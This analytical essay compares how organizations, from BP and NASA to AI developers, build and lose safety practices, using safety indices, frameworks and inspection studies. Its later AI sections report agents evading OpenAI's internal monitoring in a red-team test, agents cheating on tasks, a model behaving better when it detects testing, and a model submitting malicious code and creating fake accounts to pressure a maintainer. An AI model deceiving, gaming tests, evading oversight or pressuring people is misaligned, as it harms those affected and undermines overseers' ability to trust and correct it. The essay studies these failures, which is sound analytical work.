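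Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts, which handrails and gloves can prevent. Preventing an explosion depends on things like valves, alarms and vessel pressure. Suppose a refinery cuts its everyday injuries from 100 a year to 25 but postpones maintenance, which raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100. If an explosion would injure 180 people, the refinery's total expected injuries still fall from about 100 a year to 27, so it looks far safer even though its worst hazard is five times as likely. Larch could make a similar mistake by counting complaints about rude or inaccurate answers.

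In April 2010, the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. BP's injury figures had again shown no sign of the danger. Hudson writes in Flight Safety Australia that the rig's 110 staff were filing more than 100 safety cards a day, but that this did not help.

BP may never have applied the lessons of the first disaster to the rig. That is at least as likely as the conclusion people often draw from the two disasters, that BP forgot what it had learned. The Baker panel had studied refineries, but the rig belonged to a different business and a contractor ran it. BP could have kept every reform at its refineries and still lost control of the well, much as Microsoft may have kept its checks on new software and still mishandled a signing key. Showing decay would require evidence that BP's drilling business adopted better controls after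 2005 and then let them lapse.

### How fast learning fades

Two famous organizations can't show whether decay is normal. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from the shuttle accidents and tested it on companies that had introduced drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Testing it on a different industry was a good precaution, because almost any theory built from two accidents will fit them.

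UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies studied had a serious error, such as having to withdraw an unsafe drug. Afterward they applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. This caution faded over time. Polidoro said nothing in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at safety and a competing goal. The researchers think companies swing between the two, and that staff turnover, new executives, impatient investors and long quiet periods pull them away from safety.

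The release describes the direction of these changes but not their size or speed. Patents and articles measure where a company puts its effort, not how safe its drugs are. Trials might increase because a regulator demanded them after an error, then decrease once the regulator was satisfied, without anyone at the company learning or forgetting anything. Some decline may also be sensible, because a company that has found and fixed a fault doesn't need to keep searching for it at the same pace.

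The best figures on how quickly organizations forget safety lessons come from rocket launches. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, and that 426 of them failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

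If those rates stay constant, they give the following figures.

| Years since the launch | Left of the lesson from a failure | Left of the lesson from a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 34% |
| 2 | 79% | 12% |
| 5 | 56% | Less than 1% |
| 10 | 31% | Almost nothing |
| 17 | 14% | Almost nothing |

At the estimated rates, a lesson from failure would lose half its value in about six years, and one from success in about eight months. The last row covers the 17 years from *Challenger* to *Columbia*, and the rates may not stay constant for that long. Madsen and Desai inferred "knowledge" from how well past launches predicted later ones, and chose the rate of loss that fitted the data. They did not measure what the organizations remembered. An average across the industry is also weak evidence about NASA in particular.

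The launch organizations in the study had frequent reminders, because about one launch in eleven failed. A company whose worst hazard is a rare disaster gets hardly any. Near misses are a poor substitute, because those organizations learned poorly from them and from small failures. For example, foam came loose on both *Atlantis* in October 2002 and *Columbia* on its last flight, and the two flights differed mainly in their outcome. *Atlantis* came home safely, and NASA made only a minimal investigation. After *Columbia* was destroyed, investigators went through 30,000 documents and interviewed more than 200 people.

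Good safety can therefore undermine itself by making accidents rare. In Liu and Triantis's simulation, described in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, companies that concentrate on safety have fewer errors and so learn less from failure. But the model contains no new data, and its equations assume that attention to safety rises only after an error and fades the rest of the time, so it is useful for exploring the consequences of forgetting but isn't evidence that companies forget.

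### What slows the fading

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that the vigilance after the accident would "inevitably dissipate over time". It therefore wanted changes that would still work when people were less worried. It told NASA to give authority over technical standards to people who did not manage the schedule or the budget, to make the safety programme independent, and to report to Congress on these changes every year.

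This is a sensible response to what went wrong after *Challenger*, but the shuttle's later record is weak evidence of whether it worked. After the loss of *Columbia*, the shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, all without another loss. Even if the risk had stayed at 2% per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 64%.

Lessons seem to last better when they don't depend on anyone's memory. The booster joint redesigned after the Challenger accident never destroyed another shuttle, but the safety office set up after the same accident was too weak to question the risk from the foam that later destroyed Columbia. In software security, the use of coding standards recovered once automated tests made them easy to enforce. Larch would do well to program its release system to block any model without a completed safety test, because anyone who wanted to drop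 that requirement would then have to remove it openly.

Normalization of deviance needs a different precaution, because completing a test doesn't help if Larch keeps accepting worse results. Larch could compare every release with its original limit and require anyone who wants to change that limit to justify the whole change since then. If a release gave 62 explanations of how to make a poison, somebody would have to justify 62 against the original limit of zero, which is much harder than justifying it against 52.

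The findings on rockets also suggest investigating a near miss as if it were an accident and recording the causes while people still remember them. Madsen and Desai argue that looking for scapegoats hinders this, according to strategy+business. Journalists and regulators can also help keep a company focused on safety, but they are most interested just after a disaster, when the company least needs reminding.

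### If levels can be lost

A defender of staged models can accept nearly all of this. Hudson says that organizations can slide back down his ladder, and a model that allows for this can still describe a useful order in which to build, just as a runner who loses fitness still has to start with short runs. In a related defence, Goncalves Filho and Waterson suggest that maturity models may be better for developing an organization than for measuring it, since the discussions people have while using them may matter more than the resulting level.

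This reply is reasonable, but accepting it means dropping the claim that organizations keep a level once they reach it. A rating then describes an organization on the day of the assessment and becomes less informative each year. If Larch reached Rowan's level, it could not move its safety staff to other work. It would have to budget for staying there, which makes the staged account less encouraging for late adopters than it first appears.

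The reply also makes levels harder to define. NASA kept its layers of reviews and boards while the oversight behind them weakened. The successful managers Hudson describes still have a calculative company's systems when they begin to behave like managers in a reactive one. If an organization can have the procedures of one level and the attitudes of another, it isn't clear that it has moved between levels.

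Defenders of the stage model could answer that NASA never really reached a high level, because its safety office lacked independent authority and funding. They may be right, but they would need to make that judgment before an accident. Otherwise they could say the same of every organization whose practices decayed, and no evidence could count against the model. A stricter version of the model would predict that organizations lose advanced practices before basic ones. The software security data roughly fit that prediction, though cost could also explain them.

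## Are AI companies that started late catching up?

NASA and BP had run hazardous operations for decades before the accidents that made them reform. AI companies have had only a few years, but they announce most of their safety measures, so outsiders can put dates on them. For each of seven companies, the table below shows the number of calendar months between the release of its first widely available model and the publication of its first frontier safety framework.

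| Company | First widely released model | First safety framework | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude, March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | December 2023 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | Bard, March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 |
| xAI | Grok, December 2023 | February 2025 (draft) | 14 |
| Meta | Llama 2, July 2023 | February 2025 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM, November 2023 | None by June 2026 | At least 31 |
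| Mistral | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | None by June 2026 | At least 33 |

The dates come from the companies' own announcements. For DeepSeek and Mistral, the count stops in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finished collecting evidence. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI.

All seven companies released a model before they published a framework. Even Anthropic, whose founders wanted to make AI safer, offered Claude for six months before it published the conditions under which it would hold a model back.

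These figures depend heavily on the starting date. OpenAI had sold access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since June 2020, which would make its lag 42 months. Anthropic did not open Claude to the general public until July 2023, which would reduce its lag to two months.

A long lag also matters less if the first models could do little harm. Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that a new model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar step two months later. By then, five of the seven companies had published frameworks, so although most started late, they had frameworks by the time their models might pose this kind of risk.

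Meta and xAI both published safety frameworks in February 2025, just before a Paris summit that companies had accepted the previous year as their deadline. Their lags therefore reflect the deadline as much as how quickly either company was maturing.

### Did the practices come in the same order?

A framework is only a policy, so the next table shows when each company began the work that a framework describes. "By" before a date means the company started then or earlier.

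| Company | First reported tests for dangerous capabilities | Outside tests before release | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2023 | March 2023 | Public by early 2026 |
| OpenAI | March 2023 | March 2023 | Public since October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | By March 2024 | By 2024 | Not public |
| Meta | By July 2024 | By April 2026 | Not public |
| xAI | August 2025 | None reported | Not public |
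| DeepSeek | None reported | None reported | None found |
| Mistral | None reported | None reported | Not public |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all tested models for dangerous capabilities before they published a framework. In early 2023, for example, the group that later became the evaluation organization METR tested whether Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 could gain resources and copy themselves. This order fits SEI's model, in which people improvise a practice before anyone writes it down.

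xAI seems to have done the reverse. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) found that xAI had published no substantive tests from before a release. Two months later the company published its draft framework, and it reported its first detailed test results in August 2025. It may have run earlier tests without publishing them. If it didn't, it had thresholds for about six months without any test that could show whether a model had crossed them.

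AI companies introduced whistleblowing policies late or not at all, and gradual maturing does little to explain the first one. OpenAI published that policy only after journalists revealed that it had made departing staff sign highly restrictive promises not to criticize the company, according to the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

These companies score a perfect 1.00 for reproducibility on Guttman's test. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had all four items: capability tests, a framework, outside tests and a public whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had the first three, and xAI had the first two. Mistral, DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies in the index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had none.

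This result is much weaker than it looks because the six companies with everything or nothing would fit any order. Only the data from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can test it. If the first two each lacked one item at random and xAI lacked two, all three would fit a single order about one time in eight. The score also doesn't show xAI's reversal, because the company had both a framework and tests by 2026.

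The leaders have also dropped one of their most demanding practices, the human uplift trial, which compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without an AI model. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7, and OpenAI has not mentioned a randomized one since its report on GPT-5. In the latest edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine companies' main models.

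Anthropic had a reasonable excuse, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. The stricter staged model could also explain the loss, but so could the workload, since these trials take up many people's time and new models come out every few months.

### Four editions of one report card

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the longest record comparing companies with their peers. A panel of researchers and governance specialists reads evidence about each company and gives it letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them. The table shows the first edition, the two from 2025 (the second is the December edition, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and the latest.

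| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
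| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |

The companies at the bottom are not catching up as a group. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, the average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose from 1.67 in 2024 to 2.32 in July 2026, while the average for Meta, xAI and Z.ai rose from 0.84 to 0.95. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.83 to 1.37.

Meta is the best candidate for an exception. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition, but it would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. Its gap with Anthropic has narrowed from 1.48 to 1.34 in 19 months. At that rate Meta would need about 15 years to catch up, but at the rate of the last seven months it would need less than three and a half years.

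Some of Meta's recent work is substantial. It published a fuller framework in April 2026 and tested its Muse Spark model for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It judged the model's chemical and biological risk to be high without safeguards and moderate or lower with them. Several outside firms also tested the model.

Meta may even be ahead of OpenAI in the timing of outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets, outside testers finished with Muse Spark before Meta's staff began using it widely, whereas at OpenAI they finished after wide internal use had begun. The difference could matter because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. However, according to the main text of the same index, only OpenAI disclosed this timing, so the evidence for Meta is a little uncertain.

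xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releases. xAI's own report on Grok 4.1 showed that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. A late adopter can evidently publish a framework and then fall further behind.

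### How far to trust the scores

DeepSeek's results show how noisy the scores can be. The company had no framework and reported no tests for dangerous capabilities in any edition, yet its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47 within a year. Meta's latest gain of 0.22 is much smaller than either change. The scores of better-documented companies are probably steadier, but outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

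Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and some don't grade every area. The panel and the list of indicators have also changed between editions, with the number of indicators going from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37. The latest two editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators. Much of the general rise between 2024 and July 2025 could come from the change in indicators.

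The index also relies on what companies disclose. Meta, which *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) had described as the only American company declining to answer the institute's survey, answered it for the latest edition. xAI, which had answered before, did not. Answering counts in a company's favour under "information sharing", where Meta went from a D- to a D+ and xAI from a C to a D. With the letter grades converted to numbers, that area accounts for about three fifths of Meta's rise and two fifths of xAI's fall. Some of these changes may therefore reflect survey participation rather than model testing.

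Companies also differ in how much they disclose. The institute acknowledges in its July 2025 edition that self-regulation and public reporting are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. A Chinese company could therefore have practices that the panel never sees. Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that customers add the controls they need and outsiders can inspect the result.

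Mistral is right that a model is harder to inspect when a company keeps it to itself. But a malicious customer can also remove a downloadable model's safeguards, as reviewers complained about Meta in 2024, and the developer can't take the model back. This seems to be a reason for companies that release downloadable models to test them more beforehand, and Mistral reports no tests for the hazards in question.

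According to Axios, the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, for which the institute had recruited signatories. A single indicator can hardly explain why Anthropic scores eight times as high as Mistral, but it would be more of a problem for judging whether a C+ is a fair grade for Anthropic.

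eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. It also mentions a separate assessment from the University of California, Berkeley, published in April 2026. That assessment compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a list of recommended practices, found that they followed it to varying degrees, and called for better documentation and controls.

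SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in risk management, also rates the companies, but only on their published frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The Future of Life Institute's panel agreed fairly well that month, giving Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each a D+ for their frameworks. The two ratings are not fully independent, since the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for that area.

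Within five months of publishing their first frameworks, Meta and xAI had roughly caught up with Google DeepMind in their written policies. Training people to carry out a policy takes much longer than writing one, and neither company had caught up in testing. The July 2025 index listed only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as reporting substantive tests for dangerous capabilities.

Whistleblowing shows a similar gap between policy and conduct. The institute scored the content of each company's policy out of ten, counting details that some companies shared only in the survey.

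| Company | Quality of whistleblowing policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 |
| Google | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 |
| Meta | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 |

Meta is close to the leaders here, but the panel thought that its record undermined its policy, because it had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it. This looks like decoupling of policy from practice. The leaders have gaps too, since none reported measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking how many people who speak up suffer retaliation.

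### Promises that depend on competitors

None of these comparisons shows whether any company's practices are adequate for its own models. The panel does grade against absolute standards, and the best company earns a C+. Anthropic's score rose by only 0.02 in the year to July 2026. During that year it built Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, sometimes for less than $50 a run. If the panel's standards stayed the same, Anthropic's practices barely improved while its models became more dangerous. But its practices may have kept pace if the reviewers expected more of companies with more dangerous models.

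Changes to the companies' promises are easier to interpret. In early frameworks, companies promised to pause if a model reached a dangerous threshold before safeguards were ready. The panel concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped that promise.

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in early 2026, replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do from a more ambitious list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the industry list includes a recommendation that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

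The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must explicitly approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major part.

Anthropic's main reason was that the world could become less safe if one careful company paused. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

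A simple calculation shows when this would be true. Suppose Larch withdraws a model, and a share *x* of its users move to a rival's model that is *k* times as hazardous for each user. The total hazard falls if *xk* is below 1 and rises if above 1. If the rival's model is twice as hazardous, the pause does harm only if more than half of the users switch. This calculation leaves out research and the pace of development, which Anthropic worries about most, and the chance that a pause would persuade others to stop. Anthropic may be right, but its argument depends on quantities that are hard to estimate in advance.

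Even if the argument is sound, it changes what the promise measures. Under the old promise, a company had to match its safeguards to the danger of its own models. A promise that depends on competitors is closer to a promise to catch up with peers, so Larch could keep it just by matching Rowan.

OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. The company may adjust its safeguards in response to the risk other developers' models already create, but only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. These conditions would prevent the worst kind of race, in which each company copies the other's lowest standard, but both could still end up with weaker safeguards than their models require.

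In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of pausing if several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that neither company said what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide. The criticism is fair, but a joint pause would at least remove the problem of users moving to a less careful rival.

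Companies can also do better than they promise, which is a favourable form of decoupling. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model was skilled at hacking, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking. Such voluntary decisions offer less protection than a binding rule, because the next one will depend on who is in charge and how much money is at stake.

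### Are the models safe, or just not dangerous enough yet?

A company can't know whether its safeguards are adequate unless it can measure what its models can do, and measuring that is getting harder. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in one standard set of hacking tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that nearly all tests of that kind were now too easy for its latest models. Anthropic also found it hard to say confidently whether a model had crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so it applied the safeguards anyway. Its judgement that Opus 4.7 could not replace its senior researchers rested partly on one executive's impressions from talking to staff.

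The most informative outside opinion, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was published in October 2026, after the index had closed. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well.

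METR thought the risk (*h* − *s* in the earlier formula) was low because *h* was small, not because *s* was large. If that is right, each more capable model will make the risk less acceptable unless the safeguards improve quickly. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

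This is a sobering verdict on Anthropic, which has come first in every edition of the index. METR had not reviewed the other companies in the same way, so the verdict doesn't mean that they are safer. Anthropic also let METR see unflattering evidence and publish its criticism, which most companies on the list have not done.

METR found gaps at OpenAI as well. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring the runs in which it trains models by rewarding them for success. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI, an early adopter, lacked a fairly basic practice in mid-2026 and added it within months of the test.

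Another way to judge the result is by how often models misbehave. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
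| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The first four rows broadly agree with the index. The three leading companies each have a model that cheats fairly rarely, while xAI's model cheated in about half of its runs. But Google also made the worst model in the table, which cheated nearly eight times as often as Google's Gemini 4 Neon, even though both models were produced under the same framework and managers. A customer could have learned very little from a company-wide maturity level about which Google model to trust.

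Cheating rates have the same weakness as BP's injury rates, because a model that rarely cheats on everyday tasks could still cause a disaster. The lowest rate may also understate cheating. In a report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

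A company with good scores can still have a serious failure. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, and they say nobody was harmed. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". When the testers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the scenario as a test.

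Harm to the public is the most direct measure but also the hardest to compare across companies. The index's panel gave xAI an F for current harms, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to kill themselves. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, so it could cause more harm in total than a small competitor's chatbot even if each conversation were safer. Lawsuit counts mostly reflect a product's popularity unless they are adjusted for the number of users or conversations.

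### Did founding missions last?

OpenAI and Anthropic began by promising to put safety or the public good ahead of profit. If founding conditions leave a lasting imprint, these two companies should still behave differently from competitors that began as ordinary businesses.

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015 to benefit humanity without needing to make money for investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building human-level AI first. Under OpenAI's current framework, by contrast, a competitor's carelessness may be a reason to relax a safeguard.

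A former leader of one of OpenAI's safety teams accused the company in 2024 of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, Time reported. The next year, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to rebuild the safety staff it had lost. In October 2026, Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The extra monitoring of its training runs supports the first claim, but the second is hard to check because companies rarely announce the releases they have delayed.

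Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely out of concern about safety. The company said in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race to build more capable AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic now makes some of the most capable models in the world.

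Anthropic's critics see the same drift there as at OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down. In November he argued for laws that would bind every leading developer, while opposing a general pause. His position is convenient for a company that is ahead, and it is consistent with Anthropic's reason for changing its policy, since in both cases the company wants restraint that applies to its rivals too.

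Military work has tested the mission more directly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on it between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Reviewers still criticized the company over a reported link to an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran. Amodei answered that he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The lost contract is good evidence that some of the founding purpose survives. Amodei's answer suggests that the company can't always tell whether customers are respecting that purpose.

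The rankings give some support to the idea of imprinting, since Anthropic has come first in all four editions and OpenAI second in the last three. xAI is a counterexample. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about the dangers of AI for years, and the company began with a legal duty to benefit the public. It later dropped that duty and now has the lowest score of any American company in the index.

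The Stanford researchers could separate a founder's influence from that of later managers because half of the companies they studied had moved to a different employment model. Founders still run Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so any difference between these companies could come from what the founders want today and may not last after they leave.

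## Does outside pressure make late adopters change?

A founder's purpose may not last after the founder leaves, but laws and inspectors can put pressure on a company no matter who runs it. Outside pressure might also help a late adopter avoid the slow progression that staged models describe, or change a habit it can't change by itself. In older industries, some kinds of pressure have made work safer, while others have mostly produced paperwork.

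### Inspections assigned at random

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. These workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, and their injuries usually fall after a bad year even without an inspection. Comparing injuries before and after inspections can therefore make useless inspections look helpful, while comparing inspected workplaces with others can make good inspections look harmful. Researchers could avoid this problem in California because the state's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006.

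Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the regulator picked for inspection with 409 eligible workplaces it did not pick. Injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% in the inspected group, relative to the other group. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs, after converting the published limits from logarithms.

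In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained that each control workplace came from the same industry and region as the inspected workplace it was matched with. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of company logs because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered. That is encouraging given so much evidence that improvements fade, but the study can't show why this one lasted. An inspector may have just reminded managers about safety, taught them something, or made the company fix a particular fault, and a physical fix such as a machine guard will last longer than a reminder.

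The inspections did no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls, and employment and payroll showed no detectable decline. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

This study is the best evidence that outside pressure can change what happens to people, not only what companies write down. It is unclear how far it applies to AI, because the firms averaged 34 employees, the inspectors were enforcing settled rules about familiar hazards, and injuries were common enough to count. An inspector at Larch might not recognize a dangerous model the way they would a dangerous staircase. But the study measured only the effect of a visit. If the chance of a visit also makes other companies more careful, inspections do more good than the study found.

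Levine also warned Congress that evidence from voluntary schemes can be misleading. Members of one federal safety programme had far fewer injuries than average for their industries, but firms needed a below-average injury rate to join. If 100 firms applied and the programme had no effect, the firms that had a couple of lucky years would get in, and the programme would appear to work.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

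In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry.

INPO inspects each of the country's nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third come from other companies just for that visit. Each inspection takes five or six weeks, including two at the plant. Inspectors watch the operators handle simulated emergencies and look at maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO discourages checklists. It matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.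 In 2010 it had a budget of $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating.

Each site gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and shows them every grade. Any chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. The public never sees the grades, but INPO tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems.

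The grades also affect insurance. The companies insure their plants through a mutual insurer, which charges less for sites that INPO rates well. A company that left INPO would have to prove to the insurer that it had equally good oversight, which none has ever tried to do.

INPO needed several years to acquire this influence. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, so it sent more inspectors and letters. Eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

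Since the 1980s the American nuclear industry has had many fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and has cut its collective radiation accident rate to a sixth of its earlier level. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit. But every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the operators also gained decades of experience over the same period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has questioned whether an organization funded by the industry can be impartial.

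### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to join.

Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

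In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

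Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. King and Lenox are therefore fairly confident that membership didn't help, but much less confident that it did harm.

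In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found a worse result, with members' plants polluting 15.9% more on average than comparable plants. They tried to remove the effect of companies choosing to join by using factors that influenced membership but should not have directly affected a plant's pollution.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same.

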